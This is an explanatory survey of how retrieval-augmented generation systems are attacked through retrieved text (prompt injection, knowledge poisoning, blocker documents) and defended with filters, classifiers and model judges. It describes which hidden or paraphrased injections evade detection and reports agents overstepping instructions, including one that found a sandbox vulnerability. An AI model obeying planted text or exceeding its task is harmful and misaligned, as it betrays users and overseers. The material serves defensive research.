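# Semantic validation and context-aware sanitisation of retrieved text in retrieval-augmented generation

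## How retrieved text reaches a language model, and what an attacker can do with it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents for the question and places them in a language model's prompt, and the model answers from them. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, introduced the method in 2020. Without retrieval, a language model has only what it learned in training, so its knowledge goes out of date and it sometimes gives plausible but false answers. The fetched documents supply newer and more specific information, and they let readers check where an answer came from. Chatbots that answer from a company's manuals and search assistants that answer from the web both use RAG.

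The operator of a retrieval-augmented generation system usually has not written all the text in its collection. Anyone who can get a web page, a review or a forum comment into the collection can also get words into the prompt, and some people write text for that purpose. Defenders can use a surface filter, which checks the form of the text (forbidden phrases, hidden characters, improbable wording), or semantic validation, which checks what the text means or does before the model answers from it. After either check, they can sanitise the text by removing or rewriting the suspect part and keeping the rest.

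### From a document to an answer

A retailer's chatbot might draw its answers from product manuals, the shop's help pages and a customer forum. A customer asks it how long the guarantee on a kettle lasts.

Before a user asks a question, software splits every document into passages, also called chunks. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), passage size is a trade-off because long passages bury the main point and short ones break up the meaning. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors close together. The software stores these vectors in an index.

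When the customer asks the question, the embedding model turns that into a vector as well, and the retriever looks for the stored vectors nearest to it. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that puts the best candidates in a finer order. Only the top few passages go forward. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the two steps roughly as follows:

R(q, D) = the k documents d in D with the highest σ(E(q), E(d))

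y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the question, D the collection, E the embedding model and σ the similarity measure, often the cosine of the angle between two vectors. P is the operator's instructions, F the language model and y the answer.

The security problem is in the second line, where F takes in the question, the passages and the operator's instructions together as one stretch of ordinary language. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that applications of this kind have no reliable way to preserve the boundary between instructions and data. A forum comment about the kettle therefore reaches the model in much the same form as the retailer's own instructions.

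A defender can check text at three points on this route. A check on entry to the index runs only once per document, so it can be slow, but it cannot judge relevance to a question that nobody has asked yet. After retrieval, the question is known and only a few passages remain, so a check can compare meaning in more depth, including between documents, as Tran and colleagues note of reranking. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026) describes a filter at this second point. It asks a model whether each passage instructs an AI, whether it is filler or built to mislead, and whether it is relevant. The system uses the first two answers to decide whether to drop the passage. If the score is intermediate, it keeps the passage and answers under a prompt that asks for citations.

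The last point comes before the answer is released, when the system can compare a draft with the passages. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) test a rule for this stage that requires every sentence of the answer to carry a citation and makes the model rewrite any sentence that lacks one.

Research covers these points unevenly. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences by where the attack or defence first acts. Forty-two of the attacks begin by planting material in the collection, but only four of the defences begin there. The other defences work on retrieval, on passages already fetched, or on access rights and privacy.

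### Three kinds of harm

An indirect prompt injection attack places text in outside content so that a model reading it follows the attacker's instruction instead of the user's. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it may work without any input from the user. In the kettle example, somebody leaves a forum comment with a sentence addressed to the chatbot, and the chatbot starts recommending a different shop.

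In knowledge poisoning, the attacker adds documents to the collection so that the model repeats a false or slanted answer. The documents need not contain any instructions. For example, a few forum posts might state in an ordinary tone that a two-year guarantee runs for six months. According to Mu and colleagues, the planted text must resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to select it, and must be misleading enough to override what the model learned in training. Very little text can meet both conditions. Xu and colleagues report that PoisonedRAG, an early attack of this type, produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time on one standard set of questions, using five planted passages per question. The test assumed that the attacker knew the questions in advance and could write to the collection, which is realistic for a public forum but less so for a company's internal files.

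A blocker document makes the system refuse to answer, so the customer gets no information rather than false information. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), which introduced the term, tested several models and found that a single document was enough to block the answer to a given question. Its new optimisation method produced blockers that were easy to detect, and the paper left open whether inconspicuous ones without explicit instructions could be built automatically.

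Injection text is already on the live web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a 2026 report from the security company Zscaler, documents two campaigns. In one, a site posed as software documentation and presented a small payment as a routine step in fixing an error. In the other, a site impersonated a cryptocurrency service and included text meant to make models treat its address as the genuine one. Both operators had optimised their pages for search rankings and hidden the instructions from human visitors. Zscaler then built an agent (a model that can take actions, here browsing and paying) and ran it in a sandbox with 26 different models. Four of them made the payment. Two models accepted the fake cryptocurrency site as legitimate, each under a different set-up, but no model did when the agent also had the real service's page to compare. The other pages a search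 retrieves can therefore determine whether the model is fooled.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed 12,075 injections. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387. Many were not criminal, since over three quarters were in content that the site's own operator had published, and thousands were attempts to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material. Only 13 were attempts to extract data. A Google scan of the same archive, published in April 2026, also found mostly pranks, search-ranking tricks and unsophisticated experiments, although its count of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

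### How to score a defence

Three measures recur in this literature, and a hypothetical test shows how they differ. Suppose the retailer asks its chatbot 200 questions. For 100 of them, one of the retrieved passages contains a planted command. For each of the other 100, the chatbot retrieves five harmless passages.

The model carries out the planted command in 30 of the first 100 cases without a filter and in 6 with one, so the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted) falls from 30% to 6%. On the harmless questions, the chatbot gives 90 correct answers without the filter and 87 with it, so utility (how well the system still does the user's task) falls from 90% to 87%. The filter also removes 10 of the 500 harmless passages, a false-positive rate of 2%.

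Half of the questions in this test were under attack, but attacks are much rarer in real collections. If one passage in 10,000 is planted, a false-positive rate of two per cent means that the filter flags about 200 harmless passages for every planted one it checks.

Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. "Success" in an injection test means the model followed an instruction, while in a poisoning test it means the model gave a particular wrong answer, and the attackers have different knowledge and budgets. Xu and colleagues conclude that headline rates cannot be ranked against each other. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Protection Is Not One Event*. They coded 118 papers on RAG defences and found that work labelled "protection" measures quite different events, mostly with attacks that do not adapt to the defence. The safest comparisons are within one study,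 between the same system with and without a defence.

### What surface filters are good for

The simplest surface filter is a list of phrases that attackers are known to use. It takes very little compute to run and is accurate on attacks that match its patterns. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested 75 hand-written patterns and found a precision of 99.2%, meaning that nearly everything they flagged was a real attack. Recall, the share of attacks they caught, was 14.1% because the patterns miss new wording. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) calls pattern matching "inherently brittle" against paraphrases that keep the intent and avoid the known signatures. Official guidance also warns against relying on such lists.

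Even the high precision depends on where the list is used. Almost half of the 524 test cases in *The Mirror Design Pattern* were attacks. On the open web, Khodayari and colleagues matched 3,963 phrases against Common Crawl and got 27,860 hits, of which 43% were injections. The rest included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Google had the same problem and had to add a language model and human reviewers to check the results of its phrase search. A list is therefore reasonable for finding possible injections, but poor at determining which of them are real.

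Attackers also hide instructions in parts of a web page that readers don't see, such as comments, metadata fields, or text styled to be tiny, colourless or off-screen. About 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were hidden in one of these ways. A pipeline needs to remove hidden text before it converts the page to plain text, because afterwards nothing distinguishes it from visible text. In summarisation tests, 13 models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, with a rate of 8% for the smallest models, and in 1.1% of runs on a snapshot that preserved the page's structure.

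Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains many characters that look alike and some that have no width, so software can process a line that looks normal on screen as different text. Unicode normalisation converts variants to one standard form and strips the invisible characters. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the normalised version and raising an alert where they differ. It also insists that checks start before tokenisation, the step that cuts text into the units a model reads.

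Perplexity is a measure of how improbable a text's wording is to a language model. For a text of n words (strictly, tokens) it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability the model gave to each word after reading those before it. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely words. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) explains why defenders expected this to work: poisoned text is often incoherent, so it should score high, or at least vary more from one part to the next than genuine text does.

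The expectation holds for one family of attacks, in which an algorithm alters a text token by token until the retriever or the model responds as the attacker wants. The result tends to be gibberish. *MIRAGE* (2025) found a median log-perplexity of nearly 5 for one such method, far above that of ordinary documents. Poison written as fluent prose had a median of about 1 and was statistically indistinguishable from ordinary documents. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports much the same for fluent planted documents, using the AUC, which is the probability that a random planted passage scores higher on perplexity than a random genuine one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.548 on one set of questions and 0.760 on another. On a third set, of financial texts, the planted passages were more fluent than the genuine ones, and a filter for high perplexity missed all of them.

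### The Hidden-in-Plain-Text results

Guo and Wei's benchmark, published in January 2026, measures two of these filters most directly. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media, placed commands in five kinds of carrier, and fed the pages to RAG systems running on open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The prompt already told the model not to follow any instructions in the retrieved text. The table gives the attack success rates they measured, in per cent.

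| Where the command was placed | No filter | Hidden-text removal | Unicode normalisation | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Off-screen text | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Image descriptions | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 4.7 |

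Each filter works on the carriers it was made for and has almost no effect on others. Hidden-text removal cuts the figures in the first three rows by well over half but doesn't change the figure for zero-width characters, while normalisation does the reverse. Neither has much effect on screen-reader labels.

The 4.7% in the last column cannot be credited to cleaning the text alone, because "all defences" includes the rule that every sentence must carry a citation, and the table has no column for the two text filters together without that rule. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the absolute rates may not carry over to newer ones. The order of the defences is more reliable, since it was the same across the four models and several retrievers, and on 2,350 real web pages, where the rate fell from 22.7% to 4.3%.

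Operators have little reason to leave out the two filters, because they only slightly reduce performance. Hidden-text removal added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second, and normalisation added 5 milliseconds. With both switched on, the share of questions the system could answer fell by around two percentage points.

### Why a fluent, visible paraphrase gets through

Guo and Wei also sorted the attacks that still succeeded with the defences on. Of these, 49% were visible commands in the body of the page, 31% used odd characters inside blocks of code, and in the remaining 20% the user's own question resembled the injected task. Filters can miss the visible commands because they contain no hidden text to remove and, when written in ordinary letters, no characters to normalise. New wording won't match any phrase on the list, and fluent wording has a perplexity similar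 to that of the surrounding text. The citation rule, which acts on the answer rather than the form of the passage, reduced this group most.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a small test of how paraphrase affects detection. Of its 50 business documents, 30 contained an injected sentence reworded to match the tone of the surrounding text. A detector that combined phrase patterns with other techniques caught 22 of the 30 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. It caught all six attempts at data theft, but only three of six attempts to override instructions and one of six attempts to extract the operator's hidden prompt. Those last two types account for all eight misses. These figures are rough because there were only six cases of each type, but the paper plausibly suggests that the detector has less to measure when an injected sentence is closer in style to the surrounding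 text.

Poisoned passages are even harder for a surface filter to catch, because a false statement about a guarantee can have exactly the same form as a true one. Xu and colleagues call the general problem a "signal mismatch", in which recent attacks produce fluent text that fits the collection while many defences still look for text that stands out. They recommend basing defences on other signals, including provenance (where a piece of text came from) and how strongly a passage influences the answer.

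Checking the meaning of retrieved text is also difficult, because harmless text can contain commands. The kettle manual contains many instructions meant for its reader, such as to unplug the appliance, let it cool and never immerse the base. Guo and Wei deliberately included harmless commands like these in their benchmark as hard cases.

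## What makes a piece of retrieved text a command

A kettle manual's instruction to unplug the appliance can have the same grammar as a planted comment telling a chatbot to recommend another shop. A chatbot that only has to answer a customer's question should carry out neither, but only the comment is an attack. Work on defences often conflates three questions that help distinguish such cases: who wrote the text, whether it is phrased as an instruction, and whether the model should act on it for this user.

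The application usually knows something about who wrote the text, because it fetched the page and can record the address. A program can judge the text's form from its wording, without knowing anything about the user. Whether the model should act on the text depends on what the user asked for, so the answer can differ between requests even when the text is the same.

### The kettle page

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's chatbot how long they have to get a refund on a kettle. The retriever returns the shop's help page on refunds and the customer comments below it.

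The retailer wrote the page, which gives the correct refund period, 30 days, and asks customers to post their receipt. The page also includes a security notice that quotes a prompt injection someone once left in the comments. A stranger wrote three of the current comments. One orders AI assistants to recommend a different seller, another gives the refund period as 14 days, and the third says, without asking for anything, that AI assistants usually mention that other seller.

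| Text on the page | Author | Form of an instruction? | What the chatbot should do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True refund period | Retailer | No | Answer from it |
| Receipt instruction | Retailer | Yes | Treat it as information for the customer |
| Security notice | Retailer | Only the quoted words | Treat it as a report of an old attack |
| Planted command | Stranger | Yes | Disobey it |
| False refund period | Stranger | No | Disbelieve it |
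| Remark about assistants | Stranger | No | Leave its recommendations unchanged |

A filter that removed every instruction would take out the receipt instruction and the quoted words along with the planted command. It would keep the remark about assistants, which the stranger wrote for the same purpose as the command, and the false refund period, which is harmful but not a command.

Sorting by author looks more promising, partly because all of the stranger's text, and none of the retailer's, happens to be harmful in this example. Other customers' comments may be useful and true. The software can identify the page as coming from the retailer's website, but it can't identify who wrote each sentence unless it keeps the comments separate from the shop's own text.

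Correctly labelling a piece of retrieved text does not settle whether the system should act on it. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) give the example of an email asking for details of a share offering, which may be legitimate from a colleague but an injection from anyone else. They add that trust in a source does not authorise every instruction it contains. In one public case they discuss, the attack was in a "skill", a file of instructions that a user installs for an agent, and the user had accepted the file as trustworthy. Under the role-based account in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), a web page's author has authority over what the page contains but no authority to redefine the user's task.

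### Instructions meant for somebody else

The receipt instruction is an ordinary sentence, and document collections contain many like it. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* that emails contain requests, documentation contains setup steps and legal texts quote obligations.

Detectors often mistake such sentences for attacks. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested a combined set of RAG defences, which flagged 5.7% of harmless retrievals. Most of the errors involved legitimate text that sounded like instructions, such as technical documentation describing system commands. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) tested its detector on NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts for measuring over-blocking. Harmless technical instructions were the largest group of errors, at 30%.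 Some newer tests therefore include a control for this mistake. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), one control replaces the injection with a plain sentence addressed to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.

A model can make the same mistake when it acts. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, recounts an incident that OpenAI reported. A long-running model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It instead followed an instruction in a public code repository that called for a pull request (a proposed change to the repository's code), and it found a vulnerability in its sandbox in the process. Reynolds warns against treating the episode as prompt injection alone. Nothing in the account suggests that the repository's owners meant harm, so a check for malicious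 intent might well have found nothing wrong with the repository's text.

### Quoting a command and giving one

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "The kettle is hot" uses the word "kettle", while "'Kettle' has six letters" mentions it. The distinction also applies to whole sentences. The retailer's security notice mentions a command in order to report it, and nobody who understands the notice would think the retailer was giving the command.

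Reynolds built pairs of test items around this and related distinctions, using harmless payloads such as colour names. In one pair, the first item is a request to classify a quoted order to output a colour word, and the second is the order itself. In a pilot with 54 outputs, the models completed both halves of a pair in 12 of 24 eligible cases. This figure can't show how often quotation itself confused the models, because it covers several other kinds of distinction and the two halves of each pair differ in more than one respect.

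*The Mirror Design Pattern* tests detectors on 2,386 harmless documents about security, many of which quote or discuss attacks. Its main detector, a small classifier that works from surface features of the text, flagged 51.9% of them, or 12.3% with a higher threshold. Prompt Guard 2, a small language model trained to recognise injections by meaning, flagged 21.3%. These documents were deliberately hard cases, so the rates would be lower on ordinary text. Still, the paper concludes that the semantic model had not solved the problem of distinguishing the use of an attack from its mention either.

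On sites where programmers talk to each other, quoted attacks may outnumber real ones. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers searched a month of GitHub discussions for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed text by repository owners and AI review tools, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false positives. Of the false positives, 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of sanitisers and injection detectors. The largest group, with 53 matches, was ordinary English that contained one of the phrases by chance.

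### Requests in the form of statements

The remark about assistants poses the opposite problem, because it has no imperative to detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Speech Acts* distinguishes the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker is doing by saying it. A passenger who says "You're standing on my foot" in a crowded train is literally stating a fact, but is normally also demanding that the other person move. Philosophers call this an indirect speech act. A sentence can also contain the words of an order without giving one, as in "I intend to shut the door".

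According to the article, whether a statement is also a request depends on the speaker's intention, which the audience must be able to make out. Some philosophers doubt that indirect speech acts exist at all. In their view, a hint shows what the speaker wants but is not a request. The dispute matters in practice for a filter that reads the remark about assistants, because the same words could be plain reporting in a news article about shopping assistants, and one sentence is weak evidence of an unknown writer's purpose. Wording can still affect how a model reacts. In three closely matched cases, *ClawSafety* (2026) found that one model's response depended on whether the text was phrased as an order or as a statement.

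Speech acts also depend on authority. A passer-by cannot name a ship by declaring it named, because only someone with the right standing can do that. Philosophers say that such an act misfires. The stranger on the kettle page has no standing to command the retailer's chatbot, so the planted command misfires in the same sense, but a model may still carry it out. Reynolds therefore distinguishes authorisation (which source is entitled to direct an action) from causal sensitivity (which piece of text changes the response).

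*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a defence can't treat retrieved text as hostile just because it changed the model's behaviour, since legitimate evidence changes behaviour too. For example, the true refund period should determine the chatbot's answer.

The only thing wrong with the false refund period, like the false guarantee period in the earlier example, is that it is untrue. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) studies the same problem in the stored memory of an AI assistant. In its example, a user has 20 playlists on a music service, but a planted memory, worded like ordinary conversation, gives the number as 15. Even a perfect detector of instructions would correctly let such a sentence through, because it contains no instruction.

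### The same sentence under different requests

So far the customer has only asked a question, but other requests call for different treatment of the same text. Hermon and colleagues show this with a product review that contains an instruction. A translator must translate the instruction along with the rest. A summariser may report it or leave it out, but must not let it steer the summary.

Most tests of defences count an attack as failed if the model didn't obey the inserted text, whether it handled that text properly or ignored it. Hermon and colleagues designed a benchmark that distinguishes these two outcomes. In one example, the task is to list every university named in a document, and the inserted text is a question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the insertion answers "California". One that treats it as part of the document adds Stanford to the list,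 and one that ignores it lists only the other universities.

Across 1,168 examples, none of the 48 configurations of models and defences combined high resistance to the inserted text with high fidelity in processing it as data. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, obeyed the inserted text in 52.2% of cases and ignored it in 3.5%. After SecAlign training, which teaches a model to resist injections, it obeyed in 0.7% of cases but ignored text it should have processed in 29.0%. An ordinary attack success rate would show the drop in obedience but not the rise in ignored text.

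A delegated task goes further than translation or summary, because the user tells the model to do what a document says. Suppose the customer decides to return the kettle and asks an assistant with access to their email to follow the refund steps on the page. The receipt instruction, which was only information before, is now a step the assistant should carry out by finding the receipt and getting it ready to post. The instruction's wording and author are the same, but the customer has given the page some of their own authority by asking the assistant to follow it.

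Chang and colleagues make the same point with a document containing an instruction to send a completed report to an address. The instruction is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions. They add that the user's task and the system's rules limit this authority. The customer who delegates the refund has not asked for shopping advice, so the planted command on the kettle page remains illegitimate.

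Those limits are harder to keep when a harmful step looks like part of the task. In one of the public cases that Chang and colleagues classify, a user asked Claude to follow the setup instructions in a PDF, and an attacker had placed a destructive command among them. A rule against obeying documents would have blocked the whole task, while a topic check would have let the command through because it looked like another setup step.

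*Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports on a defence that marks parts of the prompt as data. The attacks that still succeeded all involved explicit requests to use the data as instructions. Once the developer told the model to follow the steps in a document, the model ran them with the developer's authority. The paper compares this to a server that runs `eval()` on a stranger's input, executing whatever text arrives as program code. Limits on this delegation were unreliable. In one test, the developer asked the model to follow a procedure but never to produce a certain string, which the procedure would have produced. The results split four to two across six nearly identical versions of the test. The training data contained no rules for such conflicts, and the paper suggests adding them, including rules for limited delegation.

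Many users delegate without saying so, because they name a goal and expect the agent to find the details. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested this with computing tasks. They moved a necessary detail from each request to a place where the agent would come across it, usually a file, and put an unrelated instruction next to it. In one task, the user wanted missing data recovered from a database. A note explained that a log file was corrupted and needed fixing, and also told the reader to save the operating system's kernel version. Claude Opus 4.7 used the explanation and declined the extra job. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the explanation and also saved the kernel version. Provenance could not have separated the two parts of the note, since they came from the same place.

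Their score for an agent a is

T(a) = U(a) × R(a)

U is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task, counting only runs where it saw the necessary detail and tasks it could already solve with full instructions. R is the share of runs in which the agent did not act on the unrelated instruction, counting only runs where it saw that instruction. GPT-5.5 had a higher U than Claude Opus 4.7 (85% against 77%) but a much lower R (27% against 94%), so its overall score was 23% against 72%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the gap is weak evidence about current products. The results do show that an agent can be very good at using what it reads but poor at telling which instructions belong to its task.

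### Why "ignore instructions in data" is not enough

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that existing definitions of the boundary between instructions and data are insufficient. They start from a protection in modern operating systems, which use hardware to mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both, so an attacker who writes data into memory cannot simply run it as a program. A language model with an equivalent protection would be much safer, but someone would first have to define what the protection should separate.

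Under one popular definition, the model should follow no instruction in text tagged as data. Christodorescu and colleagues say this may be too strict. An agent acts on new instructions found in data when it learns to use software from a manual, or follows a link because a page says the details are there, and users want it to do so. On the kettle page, the strict rule would stop both the planted command and the delegated refund.

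A more flexible approach ranks instructions by source. The operator's come first, then the user's, then any in retrieved text, and the system follows the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. But it must first notice the conflict. Christodorescu and colleagues write that any nuanced policy requires the agent or another tool to "explicitly and correctly identify the new instructions inside the data". To handle the security notice and the remark about assistants, the tool would have to recognise that quoted words are not an order and that a statement may be a request. The researchers describe the existing implementations as best-effort heuristics without security guarantees.

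They also argue that current definitions cover too little. A model that never followed an instruction in data could still be misled by the data, because it has to reason with that data. In their example, a tool's description includes misleading sample calls, and an agent that copies them makes bad calls without following any instruction. The false refund period misleads a model in the same way. They conclude that separating instructions from data, if anyone can achieve it, would stop a large share of injections but probably not all.

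This is an argument from principle, without experimental evidence. The later results from Hermon and Mavali support the part about strictness, because they show that models fail at useful work when they disregard too much of what they read.

Christodorescu and colleagues propose distinguishing an unwanted injection from a wanted change of plan by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. For example, an agent summarising a software issue may find that the issue depends on another and decide to summarise both, which is a small change that serves the same request. They compare agents to web browsers, which also load outside code while running. A browser usually knows the address of each script and confines the script in a sandbox, whereas current agents have trouble establishing the source of an instruction and lack reliable means of confining it.

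### Definitions that include the user's task

Several papers from 2026 define an attack partly by what the user requested. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier definition, adopted by several benchmarks, that counts any data containing a prompt as an injection. They show that the same request to delete a file can be routine clean-up in one setting and sabotage in another.

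Their framework checks four properties. Task alignment means the agent pursues goals the user authorised, and action alignment means each action serves those goals. Source authorisation means commands come from authenticated sources, and data isolation means information flows only where permissions allow. They define an indirect prompt injection as an agent following an instruction from an unauthorised source when the resulting action does not serve the user's task. If the chatbot obeyed the planted command on the kettle page, both conditions would hold. Posting the receipt during a delegated refund would serve the task, so it would not count as an injection even though the instruction came from a web page.

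To apply the definition, a system must identify which input caused an action, where that input came from and what goal the action serves. Siu and colleagues express these requirements as "oracle functions", ideal components that always give the right answer. They use these functions to specify what information a defence needs, and do not claim that anyone can build them perfectly.

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this distinction as a classification task with three classes: text with an instruction that tries to override the intended task, text with an instruction that supports it, and text with neither. In their example of a supporting instruction, a writing assistant calls a grammar checker, which may reply that the writer should simplify complex sentences. This looks like an order, but it is what the user wanted. Under a literal reading of these definitions, the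 receipt instruction belongs in the "neither" class when the customer only asks about the refund period, and in the supporting class when the customer delegates the return. Jia and colleagues found that a classifier trained on all three classes caught hostile instructions better than one trained only to separate hostile from harmless text. They attribute this to the similar wording that supporting and hostile instructions can have.

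Chang and colleagues draw nine finer distinctions. Three require knowledge of the user's task: whether the injected instruction concerns the same topic, whether it changes the agent's actions or only the content of its output, and whether it leaves the original task intact. If the user asks for a summary of an invoice, an instruction to advertise an unrelated product is off topic, while an instruction to report a lower total is on topic. The latter adds no action that a monitor could notice, so a detector has to tell it apart from the invoice's legitimate content. When Chang and colleagues sorted the attacks in nine existing benchmarks by these distinctions, 13% of the possible pairings of categories did not appear in any of the benchmarks. A good score on such a benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of how a defence handles an instruction that stays close to what the user asked.

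## Detecting injected instructions by meaning

A semantic detector checks whether retrieved text contains an injected instruction. Some are small models trained only for this task, some are general language models used as judges, and some measure activity inside the model that answers the user. Many do not receive the user's request, although the refund example shows that whether an instruction is an attack can depend on that request.

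### Small trained classifiers

Classifiers learn from examples labelled "attack" or "harmless". Most take a single piece of text and return a label or a score. Well-known classifiers include PIGuard, which was designed to reduce false positives, and Meta's Prompt Guard. Microsoft offers Prompt Shields as a service.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a classifier of this kind. They built 38,675 pairs of web pages, each consisting of a page with an injection and the same page without it. Of the injections, 32,187 came from live websites that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept the wording of each injection and rewrote the page around it to protect people's privacy.

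The pairs address a common fault in training data. If the attacks and the harmless pages come from different places, a classifier can score well by learning differences in topic or layout. For each pair, the training therefore minimises

L = ½ [ BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0) ] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

where x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ its clean copy and f the classifier's score. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard penalty for giving a page the wrong label. The last term adds a penalty, weighted by λ, when the attacked page does not outscore its copy by a margin of about m. In use, the classifier scores a page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and keeps the highest score, so the position of the injection doesn't matter.

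Some classifiers work poorly on long text. In *AgentWatcher*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that was summarising government reports. Their direct attack succeeded 86% of the time with no defence, 86% with Prompt Guard and 80% with PIGuard. The classifiers did better on AgentDojo, a standard test for agents that use tools, where Prompt Guard cut the attack success rate from 22% to 13% and PIGuard cut it to between 6% and 8%. However, Prompt Guard reduced utility from 73% to 40%, while PIGuard reduced it by only two percentage points.

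### Language models as judges

A general language model can detect injected instructions without special training if its prompt explains what counts as an injection, and it can give a reason for its verdict. Wang and colleagues say that most detectors leave the definition of an injection implicit, which makes their decisions hard to examine. Their system, AgentWatcher, published in April 2026, defines an injection with explicit rules.

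AgentWatcher runs when an agent proposes an action. It uses attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, to pick out the text that most influenced the action. By default it keeps three extracts of about 210 tokens each. A second model, the monitor, receives these extracts, a summary of the user's task, the proposed action and the rules. It writes a short reason, answers yes or no, and copies out any injected instruction it finds.

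Ten rules describe injections, such as text that overrides the operator's instructions, asks for work beyond the user's task or poses as a system message. For agents that use tools, further rules list exceptions, including harmless instructions that the task requires and text from a source the user named. The first of these would cover a delegated task such as the customer's refund.

Wang and colleagues trained the monitor, a small language model with four billion parameters, on 20,000 examples, half of which contained an injection. When an injection was present, the reward depended on how closely the monitor's copy of the injection matched the original, so a correct "yes" with the wrong text earned nothing.

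On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, and utility fell from 73% to 71%. An untrained monitor did almost as well, with attack success rates of 2% and 0% on the two attacks. A trained monitor that received the whole context instead of extracts also did almost as well. This suggests that much of the reduction comes from the prompt and its rules, although no test removed the rules. Rules written by a language model gave similar results, but one set, drawn from examples in the training data, lowered utility to 65%.

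Each check took 8.2 seconds on a data-centre processor, so Wang and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions, such as shell commands. They also describe a false positive that better wording might not prevent. A user had asked an agent to buy a pencil set, and the inbox contained an email from Alice, who wanted a light bulb and offered her own account details to pay for it. The monitor flagged the email as an injection because it involved an extra task, a payment and someone else's account, but in the benchmark the email was harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that such cases can be inherently difficult to classify without knowing how far to trust the sender.

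### Giving the detector the question as well

An instruction to delete earlier output is normal in the manual for a disk utility, but suspicious in a news story retrieved for an unrelated question. Rai (2026) uses this example in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* to argue that a detector should read the question and the passage together. The October 2026 paper presents nokast-secureRAG, a model with about half a billion parameters that writes a short reason and then labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious.

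All the training data is synthetic. One language model wrote 5,233 pairs of questions and passages, some harmless, some borderline and some containing attacks. A larger model from a different family then labelled every pair without seeing the first model's labels. The two agreed on 95.0% of the pairs, and Rai trained the detector only on those.

The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of other detectors on 659 test pairs. The last column comes from a separate test with 120 matched cases. In each case, the same sentence appears once as ordinary documentation and once as an attack, and a detector gets credit only if it labels both correctly.

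| Detector | What it reads | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nokast-secureRAG | Question and passage | 99.4 | 2.6 | 75.0 |
| Same model before training | Question and passage | 11.6 | 5.9 | 11.7 |
| ProtectAI's injection classifier | Passage | 88.8 | 7.0 | 54.2 |
| Prompt Guard | Passage | 90.0 | 69.0 | 9.2 |
| Llama Guard 3, a general safety model | Passage | 43.7 | 45.9 | 26.7 |
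| Phrase filter | Passage | 68.8 | 12.9 | 17.5 |

Prompt Guard caught most attacks but flagged so much ordinary documentation that it rarely got both versions right. Rai blames the missing question.

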